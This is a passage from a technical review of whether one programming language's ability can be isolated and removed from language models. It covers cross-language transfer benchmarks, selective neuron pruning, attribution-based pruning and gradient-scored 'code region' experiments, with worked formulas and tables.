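New programming languages are a natural test of transfer because a model can know a lot about programming but almost nothing about the language. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, 2026) used Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages whose first stable versions appeared in 2024. They translated three sets of programming problems into both languages and tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models on the same problems in nine languages.

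The results for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B Instruct are typical. Scores are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, and McEval-Hard is the hardest of the three sets.

| Language | Public GitHub repositories | HumanEval | McEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 89.6 | 70.6 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 83.3 | 72.6 |
| R | 981,000 | 56.5 | 47.9 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 76.0 | 62.1 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 68.1 | 33.0 |
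| Gleam | 2,900 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 11.0 | 0.9 |

Racket has about a thousandth as many repositories as Python, yet the model solved two thirds of the HumanEval problems in it. Scores were higher in Lua than in R in 11 of the 12 comparisons across models and problem sets, even though Lua has fewer repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest this is because Lua is more like Python. But transfer wasn't enough for models to do well in Gleam or MoonBit. Many of the problems they did solve in those languages were trivial, such as computing the volume of a cube. For that problem, the prompt already supplied the first line of the function, and the rest looked the same as in Java.

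The models learned the new languages from very little data. The researchers trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 Coder for five passes over 28 million tokens of Gleam code and documentation. They then subtracted the original base model's weights from those of the instruction-following version and added the difference to the newly trained model, which restored its ability to follow instructions. The model solved 56.2% of the HumanEval problems in Gleam and 26.1% of the McEval-Hard problems. For MoonBit, with 14 million tokens, the scores were 50.7% and 32.6%. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of tokens, so the model must have reused most of what it already knew about programming.

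### Esoteric and altered languages

Esoteric languages are a harsher test, because their inventors made them deliberately awkward. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single character, for moving along a tape of numbers and changing them. Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems and tested five models on them in five such languages, with the documentation in the prompt. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, but the highest score in the esoteric languages was 11.2%, and no model solved any problem in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

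However, models can score much higher when they can use tools. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six models on four of the five languages, letting them edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 at its extra-high reasoning setting averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, but Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3%. Both leading models solved every problem in Whitespace. In an earlier test reported on the EsoLang-Bench website, OpenAI's Codex agent scored only 13.8% in Brainfuck.

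The strongest models often avoided writing Brainfuck, which was unfamiliar to them, by writing a Python program that generated it. They then ran the result and corrected the generator. In one case, Opus 4.6 failed with a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program that it wrote directly and succeeded with a 24,500-byte program that it generated. The generator could name positions on the tape and reuse pieces of code, neither of which is possible in Brainfuck.

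When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. GPT-5.4 solved only two problems in a single attempt without tools, so feedback from running the code probably helped as well. Generators written in languages other than Python also worked. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved 77 and 63 problems with JavaScript generators, and 79 and 55 with Rust generators.

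Esoteric languages are hard partly for reasons unrelated to training data, since people find Brainfuck hard to write too. Testing models on an altered version of a familiar language avoids this problem. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) invented ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, so the first item in `users` is `users[1]`. They asked GPT-4 and other models of the time to run and write ThonPy programs, and included simple indexing questions to check that the models understood the rule. The models did substantially worse in ThonPy than in Python.

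ThonPy keeps all of Python's syntax and libraries, so missing knowledge of those can't explain the drop. Julia also numbers from 1, and GPT-4o still solved 72.4% of the Julia HumanEval problems that Giagnorio and colleagues gave it. A plausible explanation is that Python habits interfered with the new numbering. However, the ThonPy result is from 2023, and agents have since succeeded on much stranger languages, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do with an interpreter.

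### Program logic, syntax and libraries

To write a working program, a model needs a method for solving the problem, the grammar of the language, and knowledge of its libraries and rules. These don't transfer equally well from one programming language to another.

The errors models make in Gleam and MoonBit help to separate knowledge of a language from general coding ability. Giagnorio and colleagues counted a failure as syntactic if the program violated the language's grammar, and as semantic if the program was grammatical but crashed or failed a test. Syntactic errors made up about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures in these new languages and as many as 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam. They made up less than 10% of failures in most established languages, but about 30% in Java.

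Syntax errors account for only part of the gap. GPT-4o solved 7.6% of the HumanEval problems in Gleam. If two thirds of its failures on this set were syntax errors, about 38% of its programs were syntactically valid, and only a fifth of those passed all their tests. In Python, 91% of all its programs passed. GPT-4o could evidently solve most of these problems, so the remaining failures in Gleam probably came from the language's libraries and other rules. For example, a syntactically valid program can still call a library function that doesn't exist.

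Further training reduced syntactic errors to fewer than 20% of failures, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model still solved only 12.5% of the McEval-Hard problems in Gleam. Adding the weight difference described above raised this to 26.1%, even though the difference came from models that had seen almost no Gleam. So at least some of the missing ability was general and could come from training on other material.

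Sharma and Chopra found a similar division when they tested GPT-5.4 without tools on the esoteric languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before they could run. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% did, and the most common failure was a program that ran but gave the wrong output. The model often had the right general algorithm but made mistakes in implementing it, such as moving one position too far along the tape.

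Evidence from much larger projects also suggests that program logic transfers. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line program for working with evolutionary trees, in several programming languages. This shows that the models can preserve a program's behaviour while changing the language, but it doesn't isolate transfer, since they had presumably seen plenty of code in the languages they used.

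### What transfer means for removing a language

A language is harder to remove when coding ability transfers well between languages, because the model can still get program logic from the languages that remain. A model that has lost only what is specific to Python may fail nearly every Python test at first, as Qwen did in Gleam, then recover much of the ability after training on tens of millions of tokens. Such a removal can still count as a success by the strictest standard, but the recovery would be a problem if Python were a dangerous capability.

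Low transfer between programming languages makes removing just one of them more promising. If reinforcement learning in Python improves only Python, that improvement might be reversible without much harm to Ruby. The language-specific part of coding ability is also large, since a model without it can drop from solving 90% of problems to solving less than 10%. However, low transfer doesn't prove that this part occupies separate weights, because two skills can share neurons through superposition even if training on one doesn't improve the other.

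The same two languages can look closely related or almost unrelated, depending on the measure. Scores on Gleam before training suggest that it shares little with Python, but the speed at which Qwen learned Gleam suggests that the two languages share a great deal. Both can be true because writing a working program takes program logic as well as knowledge of the language, and Qwen mainly lacked knowledge of Gleam.

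Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, adding Python lowered the loss in all six other languages, but only Java lowered the loss in Python. Leaving Python out of pretraining might therefore weaken a model's ability in the other languages more than training on those languages could make up for the missing Python. Removing Python from a finished model might affect them less, because the model may keep general skills it first learned from Python. The mixture experiments can't show how well other languages make up for a missing one, because every model was tested on a language it had trained on. Roland and colleagues tested this more directly by leaving Lisp out of training.

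Tools further weaken the effect of removing a language. The agents that generated Brainfuck from Python, JavaScript or Rust needed little ability to write Brainfuck directly. A model without Python could perhaps generate Python from Java in a similar way, given Python's documentation and an interpreter. Testing only single attempts without tools would not detect this ability. In Brainfuck, such a test would have put GPT-5.4's ability at 2.5% instead of 98.8%.

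## Pruning code out of text compared with pruning Python out of code

Transfer between languages suggests that Python and Java share much of a model's coding ability, but it doesn't show whether either can be removed from the weights. In *LLM Modularity*, a 2023 report on the forum LessWrong, Nicholas Pochinkov tested this by deleting neurons, trying to remove code from models that also handle ordinary text, then Python from models that also handle other programming languages. Pochinkov used the same method and models in both cases, so the results are comparable. Removing code worked moderately well, but removing Python barely worked in the smallest models and worked only a little in the largest. Pochinkov and Schoots refined the method, which they call selective pruning, in their 2024 paper.

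### How selective pruning chooses neurons

Because most neurons are near zero on any given input, Pochinkov and Schoots treat zero as a neuron's default state, and they measure its importance to a dataset by how far its activations depart from zero. Take a dataset of $N$ tokens, and let $z_k$ be the neuron's activation at token $k$ and $\bar z$ the average of these activations. The paper compares four measures:

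$$I_{freq} = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } z_k > 0}{N}, \qquad I_{abs} = \frac{|z_1| + |z_2| + \dots + |z_N|}{N},$$

$$I_{rms} = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_N^2}{N}}, \qquad I_{std} = \sqrt{\frac{(z_1 - \bar z)^2 + \dots + (z_N - \bar z)^2}{N}}.$$

These are the share of tokens on which the neuron is positive, the average size of its activations, their root mean square (which gives large activations more weight) and their standard deviation. They can rank neurons very differently. Here are two invented neurons, one rarely but strongly active and the other often but weakly active.

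| Measure | Activation of 10 on 1% of tokens | Activation of 0.2 on 50% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $I_{freq}$ | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| $I_{abs}$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $I_{rms}$ | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| $I_{std}$ | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The choice of measure made little difference for feed-forward neurons in the OPT model family but a substantial difference in the Galactica family. Pochinkov and Schoots judged $I_{abs}$ the most reliable measure overall. The earlier forum report used $I_{freq}$ for feed-forward neurons.

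A neuron that matters to code may matter just as much to prose, so the method ranks neurons by a ratio:

$$Score(n) = \frac{I(D_{forget}, n)}{I(D_{retain}, n) + \epsilon},$$

where $I(D, n)$ is the importance of neuron $n$ to dataset $D$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.30 on code and 0.02 on prose. Its score is about 15, so it goes early. A neuron that responds to loops might average 0.30 on Python and 0.28 on code in general. Its score is then about 1.1, and the method leaves it in place for a long time even though Python depends on it.

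The procedure is a loop:

1. Run the model on about 100,000 next-token predictions from each dataset and record the activations.
2. Compute every neuron's score.
3. Set the highest-scoring 2% of the feed-forward neurons to zero.
4. Measure accuracy on both datasets, then start again with the pruned model.

After 50 rounds no feed-forward neurons are left. Someone who wanted a usable model would stop much earlier, for example once accuracy on the retain set had fallen by a chosen amount. (In the pseudocode that Pochinkov and Schoots print, the two datasets have changed places, so anyone who followed it literally would delete the neurons most important to the retain set. The definition of the score has them the right way round.)

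Recalculating the scores in every round matters mainly in the later stages. When Pochinkov and Schoots scored the neurons of OPT-1.3B only once, the results were about as good at first, but later, accuracy on code sometimes rose as they deleted more neurons. Pochinkov's forum report had described similar rebounds even with recalculation. One tentative explanation was that some neurons suppress coding ability, so deleting them restores it.

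Selective pruning takes little compute. It needs no gradients, and all the paper's experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card. But its measure of importance is crude, since a neuron can be very active and still have little effect on the output if its outgoing weights are small. The neuron-by-neuron ablation that Michaud and colleagues used is more direct but requires many more runs of the model.

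The language models were Meta's OPT and Galactica, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and RoBERTa, which fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. OPT, Galactica and Pythia each came in three sizes, from about 125 million to just under 7 billion parameters. The forum report covered only OPT and Galactica.

### Pruning trajectories and the separability percentage

Plotting the accuracy a model retains on text (horizontal axis) and on code (vertical axis) after each round shows how selective the pruning is. The unpruned model is at (1, 1), and the pruning trajectory runs from there to (0, 0). Deleting neurons at random harms both abilities about equally, so the trajectory is roughly diagonal. A perfect removal of code would go straight down to (1, 0) and reach (0, 0) only if pruning continued into the neurons that serve text.

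Pochinkov summarised each trajectory by the area beneath it, scaled so that the diagonal has an area of 1. The area can then range from 0 to 2, and the separability percentage is its distance from the diagonal's value:

$$\text{separability} = 100 \times |1 - \text{area}|.$$

The paper gives enough figures for a worked example, though it doesn't use the percentage itself. In OPT-6.7B, reducing accuracy on code by around 35% cost 5% of the accuracy on text, and reducing it by around 80% cost 20%. The trajectory therefore passes through (0.95, 0.65) and (0.80, 0.20). With straight lines between the known points, the scaled area is

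$$2 \times \left( 0.05 \cdot \frac{1 + 0.65}{2} + 0.15 \cdot \frac{0.65 + 0.20}{2} + 0.80 \cdot \frac{0.20}{2} \right) = 2 \times 0.185 = 0.37,$$

which makes the separability about 63%. Swapping the axes would turn the area into 1.63 and leave the percentage unchanged, which is the reason for the absolute value. The straight lines are a guess, and if the real curve sags below them the percentage is somewhat higher.

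The pruned model would be less useful than the 63% figure suggests, because the drops are relative to the unpruned model. The paper reports that the smaller OPT-1.3B correctly predicts about 70% of tokens in code and 51% in text before pruning. If the larger model started at the same accuracies, the point at (0.95, 0.65) would mean 46% on code and 49% on text, so it would still predict nearly half the tokens in a program. The point at (0.80, 0.20) would mean 14% on code, but only 41% on text. Perplexity shows the same trade-off. In the largest OPT model, pruning that multiplied perplexity on code by 64 also doubled it on ordinary text.

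The percentage also counts parts of the trajectory that have no practical value. In the example, more than 40% of the area comes from the final line, where the model has already lost at least a fifth of its accuracy on text. Two methods could have the same separability percentage even if only one could remove much coding ability with an acceptable loss of accuracy on text. Pochinkov calls the metric flawed and notes that comparing each result with random pruning on the same model would be better.

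### Code against text and Python against code

With those cautions, here are the percentages from *LLM Modularity*.

| Abilities to separate | Smaller models | Larger models | Range of areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and general text | 45–65% | 65–75% | 0.3–0.7 when keeping only code, 1.4–1.7 when removing code |
| Python and code in general | 0–20% | 20–35% | 0.7–1.3 |

Separability of Python from code was below 10% in the smallest models, which have 125 million parameters, and between 25% and 35% in the largest, which have 6.7 billion. Pochinkov describes the Python trajectories for the small models as almost identical to random pruning, so a figure of a few per cent in those models probably means that the method found nothing specific to Python.

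The paper repeats the Python experiment with more models and concludes that Python is less separable from code than code is from general text, but it presents the results only as graphs. Both works therefore support this ranking, though the percentages come only from the forum report.

The forum report probably understates how separable code is from text. Its text dataset still contained the code that the later paper filtered out of the Pile, so even pruning that removed only coding ability would have lowered the score on text. Correcting this would widen the gap between the two comparisons.

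The percentages can also give a rough estimate of how much two abilities share. Return to the simple case in which a share $s$ of each ability is common to both and the rest is specific to one of them. An ideal method first deletes everything specific to the target, which takes the model from (1, 1) to $(1, s)$. It then has to delete the shared part, which lowers both abilities together and takes the model to $(1-s, 0)$. The area beneath this path is a triangle with two sides of length $s$, so its scaled area is $s^2$ and

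$$\text{separability} = 100 \times (1 - s^2).$$

A separability of 70% for code and text corresponds to $s \approx 0.55$, and 30% for Python and code corresponds to $s \approx 0.84$. In this simplified model, these values of $s$ are upper limits, because a poor choice of neurons lowers the separability just as real sharing does. The OPT-6.7B figures suggest that the choice of neurons was imperfect. Ideal pruning would have removed the first part of the coding ability without reducing accuracy on text, but removing the first 35% already reduced that accuracy by 5%.

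In both comparisons, the abilities were easier to separate in larger models, and the effect of size was much stronger for Python. One possible reason is that a small network has to reuse neurons for several languages, while a larger one has enough neurons to use some only for Python. For code and text, Pochinkov guessed that the 175-billion-parameter version of OPT would be "slightly more modular, but not by much".

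### Why keeping only code hits a wall

Pochinkov also ran the pruning in reverse, to keep code and remove everything else. In larger models the two trajectories looked roughly like mirror images, but the attempts to keep only code tended to reach a point where further cuts to the model's ability on text also damaged its ability on code.

Pochinkov's tentative explanation is that code contains many comments, and a model needs good general English to predict them. The paper's list of the 50 most common tokens in Python files supports this, since it includes "the", "of", "to", "and", "is" and "License" alongside `import`, `self` and `def`. "License" presumably comes from the copyright notices at the top of many files. The names in a program add more English.

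The overlap can limit pruning more in one direction than the other because it makes up a different share of each dataset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that comments and English names account for 20% of the tokens a model predicts correctly in code, and that the English needed to predict them is also enough to predict 60% of the tokens it gets right in prose. Removing code without harming prose can then lower accuracy on code to a fifth of its original level, while removing prose without harming code can lower accuracy on prose only to three fifths.

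The asymmetry was clearest when Pochinkov pruned only attention neurons. At every model size, this worked much better for removing code than for keeping only code. When the goal was to keep only code, some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than choosing at random.

### Feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and dropout

Pochinkov and Schoots measured the gap between the percentage of accuracy lost on code and the percentage lost on text as they pruned each part of the network. They then compared the parts by the largest gap reached. A larger gap means more selective pruning.

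| Neurons pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward neurons were clearly a better target for pruning than attention in every model except Pythia, where the two were equal. Pochinkov had suggested in the forum report that feed-forward layers are more task-specific and attention more general, at least in the early layers.

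Deleting whole attention heads was much less selective than deleting individual attention neurons. In a separate test with a different accuracy measure, it produced gaps of 15 to 19 points, compared with 35 to 38 for neurons. Two of the three rows in that test have identical figures for OPT and Galactica, which may be a copying error. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization*, by contrast, found that removing five heads was enough to destroy mathematical ability. The difference may come from the ability being removed or from how the heads were chosen. Pochinkov and Schoots scored each head by averaging over its neurons, which can hide a few specialised ones.

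Pochinkov also suspected that neurons were the wrong units, since a feature can lie along a direction that combines many of them. For attention layers, one can rotate the coordinates without changing what the network computes, because no function such as $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding natural axes, made no useful difference. This result rules out one convenient rotation but not superposition, in which no set of perpendicular axes would separate the features.

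Pythia was also less separable overall than the other language models, which Pochinkov and Schoots attribute to its being trained without dropout. Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any single one. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa were trained with dropout, at a rate of one tenth. The result surprised Pochinkov and Schoots, who had expected dropout to make abilities harder to remove by causing the network to store each one in several places. They point to an earlier finding that dropout suppresses superposition, which would leave each neuron with fewer unrelated functions.

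The other differences the paper lists don't fit the pattern. Pythia uses the same activation function as Galactica and RoBERTa, and it has bias terms, as OPT does. But the model families also differ in their training data and many other details of training. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without dropout, then prune both versions. Pochinkov and Schoots instead propose adding dropout to attention neurons as future work. If dropout is the cause, developers could make abilities easier to separate by changing how they train a model, before anyone decides what to remove.

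### Removing birds from an image classifier

Pochinkov and Schoots applied the same method to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The models sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. The forget set was the bird classes, of which the paper lists 56, and the retain set was everything else. The paper describes birds as highly separable from the other classes, but again gives only a graph.

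In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, pruning the class "rocket" reduced accuracy on that class from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. Pruning "mushroom" reduced accuracy on that class from 94.7% to 3.0%, and on the others from 89.8% to 89.5%.

The difficulty of removing a narrow ability from a broader one depends on how much computation they share. Recognising birds is part of recognising objects, just as writing Python is part of writing code, but the bird ability can be easier to remove. An image classifier needs edge and texture detectors to recognise anything, but it can recognise a teapot without knowing what distinguishes a goldfinch from a junco. A language model that writes Java still needs most of the computation it uses to follow the logic of a Python program.

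The bird experiment was easier in other ways too. Its retain set contained no birds, while the Code dataset contained Python. A classifier also only chooses one label from a fixed list, each with its own output, whereas a language model uses the same tokens for many purposes. However, the average over more than 900 remaining classes could hide damage to the few that most resemble birds. Similarly, in the Python results, a small average loss on code could hide a large loss in whichever language is closest to Python.

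### How much the Python inside the Code dataset matters

The Code dataset comes from Hugging Face's *GitHub Code Dataset*, a collection of 115 million files in 32 programming languages, totaling about a terabyte. Python files apparently remained in the retain set, but judging by the arithmetic, they probably don't explain the low percentages.

Let $p$ be Python's share of the Code dataset, and suppose the model is equally accurate in every language. Under a perfect method, the trajectory goes from (1, 1) to $(1-p, 0)$, and the scaled area beneath it is $p$. The highest separability anyone could measure is therefore

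$$100 \times (1 - p).$$

For contamination alone to reduce a perfect score to 30%, Python would have to make up 70% of the dataset. Its real share is probably far smaller. Hugging Face's *CodeParrot Dataset Cleaned*, a different collection of Python files from GitHub, contains about 50 gigabytes in 5.4 million files, which is around 5% of the larger dataset by both size and number of files. The comparison is rough because the cleaned collection leaves out duplicates and low-quality files. Python's share of a sample could also vary by chance, since 100,000 tokens came from only about 100 texts. But even a 20% share would allow a separability of 80%.

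Contamination should not have affected the choice of neurons either. Write $r$ for the ratio between a neuron's importance to Python and its importance to the other languages. Because $I_{abs}$ and $I_{freq}$ are plain averages over tokens, a neuron's importance to the mixed dataset is a weighted average of the two. Ignoring $\epsilon$, its score is

$$\frac{r}{p\,r + (1 - p)}.$$

This rises whenever $r$ rises, so the neurons come out in the same order as they would with a clean retain set.

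A less obvious flaw is that Hugging Face's *GitHub Code* includes TeX, a language for typesetting documents. TeX files are often mostly prose, so a model can stay accurate on them after losing much of its programming ability. Without these files, the measured damage from removing Python might have been slightly greater, making Python look harder to separate.

### What token accuracy leaves out

Neither work tested whether the pruned models could write programs that run. Pochinkov noted in the forum report that small changes in loss can mean large changes in ability, so the true results might be worse than the percentages suggest. This is mostly a risk for the ability that pruning is meant to keep, because a drop that looks minor on a pruning trajectory could destroy most of it. Suppose a short Java program contains 20 difficult tokens and the model gets each of them right with probability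 0.95. It then completes the program correctly about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). Lowering the per-token probability by 5%, to 0.9025, reduces the success rate to about 13%.

To discount the easiest tokens, Pochinkov and Schoots used a second measure that ignored the 50 most common tokens and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's top ten. Pruning looked slightly more selective on this measure. That is reassuring, but predicting less common tokens is a much weaker test of coding ability than writing code that passes a unit test.

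The models are also old and small by current standards. Pochinkov's follow-up, *Modularity in Transformers* (2024), pruned Mistral 7B, a somewhat newer model. Pruning for code reduced accuracy on code to 78% of its original level, while accuracy on most other kinds of text stayed at 93% to 99%. The exception was StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming, where accuracy fell to 86%. The method therefore still finds neurons that matter more to code than to most text, and the other text it harms most is text that contains code. The follow-up did not test Python separately, so it doesn't show whether Python has become easier to separate in newer models.

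The original procedure may not carry over to newer models without changes. Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned Llama 2 7B to stop it writing toxic comments. A single step that removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons worked well. After two such steps the model could collapse, scoring zero on a general-knowledge exam and reaching a perplexity above 100,000. Pruning attention neurons alone did not cause this. The researchers suspect that the whole network depends on a few feed-forward neurons with very large activations. OPT's performance, in contrast, declined fairly smoothly as they removed 2% of its feed-forward neurons at a time.

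The percentages also don't measure how much of the removed ability would return after a little training. Michaud et al. and Roland et al. did retrain their models, but both measured performance on code by loss, so their results don't show how many working programs a model can write after losing one language.

Pochinkov and Schoots also leave open whether their method removes a model's grasp of programming or only its ability to handle text laid out like code. Asking the pruned model in plain English how to sort a list could help distinguish the two. Later localisation studies instead start by looking for neurons that respond to only one language.

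## Looking for neurons and weights that serve one language

Selective pruning, which ranked neurons by how active they were, found almost nothing specific to Python in small models. Later studies estimate importance more directly, remove single weights as well as whole neurons, and compare more languages. They have found small sets of weights whose removal leaves a model almost unable to write a working program. They also report neurons that respond mainly to one language, but their results differ on whether deleting those neurons harms that language more than related ones.

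### Estimating the effect of a cut

The surest way to learn whether a neuron matters is to delete it and measure the loss again, but a language model has too many neurons for that. Michaud and colleagues used a shortcut when they moved from small parity networks to a Llama model. To first order, any change in the weights changes the loss by the gradient times the change, which is the same approximation that describes how a training step on Python affects Java. Deleting a group of weights $g$, such as all the weights of one neuron, moves each of them from $\theta_i$ to zero. The estimated damage, or attribution score, is therefore

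$$\hat{s}_g = \left| \sum_{i \in g} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} \cdot (-\theta_i) \right|.$$

A single gradient computation on Python files gives the score of every neuron. For example, if a neuron has only two weights, 0.5 and −2, with gradients 0.4 and 0.08, the products are 0.20 and −0.16. These nearly cancel, so the neuron scores their sum, 0.04. Scored separately, the two weights would get 0.20 and 0.16. A method that cuts individual weights can therefore single out parts of a neuron that looks unimportant as a whole.

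Michaud and colleagues checked the estimate against real deletions in Llama-3.2-1B. The logarithms of the estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.80 for feed-forward neurons, but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream. Deleting one of those dimensions removes every weight in the model that reads from it or writes to it, which is probably too large a change for a linear estimate.

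### Pruning Llama down to Python

Michaud and colleagues tried to keep Llama-3.2-1B's Python ability and discard the rest. They scored the model's neurons and residual dimensions on 1,024 Python documents, deleted those with the lowest scores, and trained what remained on more Python. For comparison, they deleted the same number of components at random from another copy of the model and trained it the same way.

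The randomly pruned model started out worse but caught up. In one pair of runs, both models had lost 50% of their neurons and 20% of their residual dimensions. After 5,365 training steps, the model pruned by attribution had returned to the original loss on Python, about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301. If Llama's Python ability were located in a distinct set of neurons, random pruning should have destroyed about half of that set and left the model lastingly worse at Python. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the relevant features aren't divided between separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least not between neurons that attribution pruning can identify.

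However, long retraining can hide a real difference. A network that had Python neurons could lose half of them and rebuild what it needed in the neurons that were left. If these runs used batches of the same size as the models that Michaud and colleagues trained from scratch, 5,365 steps amount to about 350 million tokens of Python. By comparison, Qwen learned Gleam, a language it had hardly seen, from 140 million tokens (five passes over 28 million).

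Relearning probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning followed by retraining gave a much lower loss on Python than training a new model, even when the new model learned from the outputs of the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The surviving neurons must have carried over something useful. It was probably spread widely through the network, since keeping randomly selected neurons worked about as well as selecting them deliberately.

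The comparison was also less demanding than it looks. With a correlation of 0.05, the attribution scores for residual dimensions were close to random, so for those components the experiment partly compared one random choice with another. More importantly, the scores came from Python alone, so a neuron that predicts English comments and one that predicts Python's colons can both score high, and the method can't distinguish them. The experiment shows that many different halves of the network are enough to handle Python, but not whether some neurons serve only Python. Michaud and colleagues did not measure what their pruned models could still do outside Python.

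### Weights that code needs more than prose

Other researchers instead look for the weights that coding needs. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Coding Spot*, fine-tuned three Llama models on each of ten programming languages, only to obtain gradients. They gave each weight the score $|\partial L / \partial \theta_j| \cdot |\theta_j|$, added up its scores across the languages, and set the highest-scoring weights of the original model to zero. They left Python out of the ten so that HumanEval, whose problems are in Python, would test whether the chosen weights serve programming in general.

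Deleting only 0.0025% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or one in 40,000, reduced its HumanEval score from 97.56 to 20.12, and deleting 0.25% reduced it to zero. In the preprint's abstract, and again in the published version (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues claim that such changes leave other abilities largely intact, but the preprint's figures contradict this. Deleting 0.25% of the weights also reduced the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76.72 to 0.15. Its average over five general tests fell from 66.30 to 29.79, and the other two models also ended near 30. A model that guessed on the multiple-choice tests and solved no mathematics would score about the same. These weights evidently matter a great deal to nearly everything else as well as to code. The preprint also reports no comparison with deleting the same number of other weights.

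Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, kept this score and removed the weights that ordinary text needs. Take a collection of texts $\mathcal{D}$ that falls into domains $d$ (programming languages, or human languages for prose), and let $G_{d,j}$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to weight $\theta_j$, added up over all the texts in domain $d$. The importance of that weight is

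$$I_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta_j) = \sum_{d} |\theta_j| \cdot |G_{d,j}|.$$

The formula combines the gradients from all of a language's files before taking the absolute value, so gradients can cancel within a language but not between languages. If training on Java would raise a weight and training on Go would lower it, the weight therefore counts as important to both.

Kum and colleagues computed the score once on a code collection $\mathcal{C}$, again made up of ten languages without Python, and once on $\mathcal{W}$, Wikipedia articles in six human languages. They then took the top fraction $k$ of weights for code and struck out any that were also in the top fraction $k$ for text:

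$$R = top_k(I_{\mathcal{C}}) \setminus top_k(I_{\mathcal{W}}).$$

As a control, they deleted weights from outside this region, with the same number in each weight matrix and the same distribution of sizes. The results for $k = 0.5\%$ are below. HellaSwag tests common sense, and perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Weights deleted | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
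| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| | Code region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| | Control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.26 |
| | Code region | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.84 |
| | Control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.28 |
| | Code region | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.47 |
| | Control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.94 |

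After the region was removed, none of the three models could write correct Python programs, while the control deletion lowered scores by only a few points. The damage therefore depended on which weights were removed rather than their number or size. Subtracting the text weights also seems to have helped preserve other abilities. When Kim and colleagues deleted 0.25% of Llama 3.1 8B, its HellaSwag score fell to about chance, whereas in Kum and colleagues' version of the experiment it fell only from 78.6 to 71.0. The comparison is loose because the two groups obtained their gradients differently and must also have scored the tests differently (the intact model scores 97.56 on HumanEval in one paper and 62.8 in the other).

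Deleting the region also hurt mathematics. In the larger Llama model, the GSM8K score fell 56.5 points below the control, though in the other two models the difference was only 7 or 8 points. Kum and colleagues call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". The subtraction removes only weights in the top 0.5% for text, so a weight that ranks just outside that group stays in the region. One of their side measurements suggests that many such weights remain. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B with a pruning method called Wanda, using English web text as calibration data to determine which weights to keep. Wanda deleted 30% of the weights in each layer but only about 0.5% of those in the code region.

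### Why the code region can't settle the question about Python

A region found without any Python files disables Python completely, but the way the region is built almost guarantees that it consists of weights the languages share. These results therefore don't show that Python has no weights of its own. Here are four invented weights with their scores.

| What the weight serves | Total over ten languages | Score on text | In the region? |
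|---|---|---|---|
| Loops in any language | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| English words in names and comments | 10 | 8 | No, text needs it too |
| Java's syntax | 6 | 0 | Only if the cut-off is low |
| Python's syntax | 0 | 0 | Never |

Adding up the languages favours weights that many of them use. A weight that served only Python would score zero, because the code collection contains no Python, so the method could never select it, however many such weights there were. What the experiment does show is that Python programs depend on weights that other languages also use, which fits the evidence from transfer. To look for Python's own weights with the same score, one would have to subtract the other languages as well:

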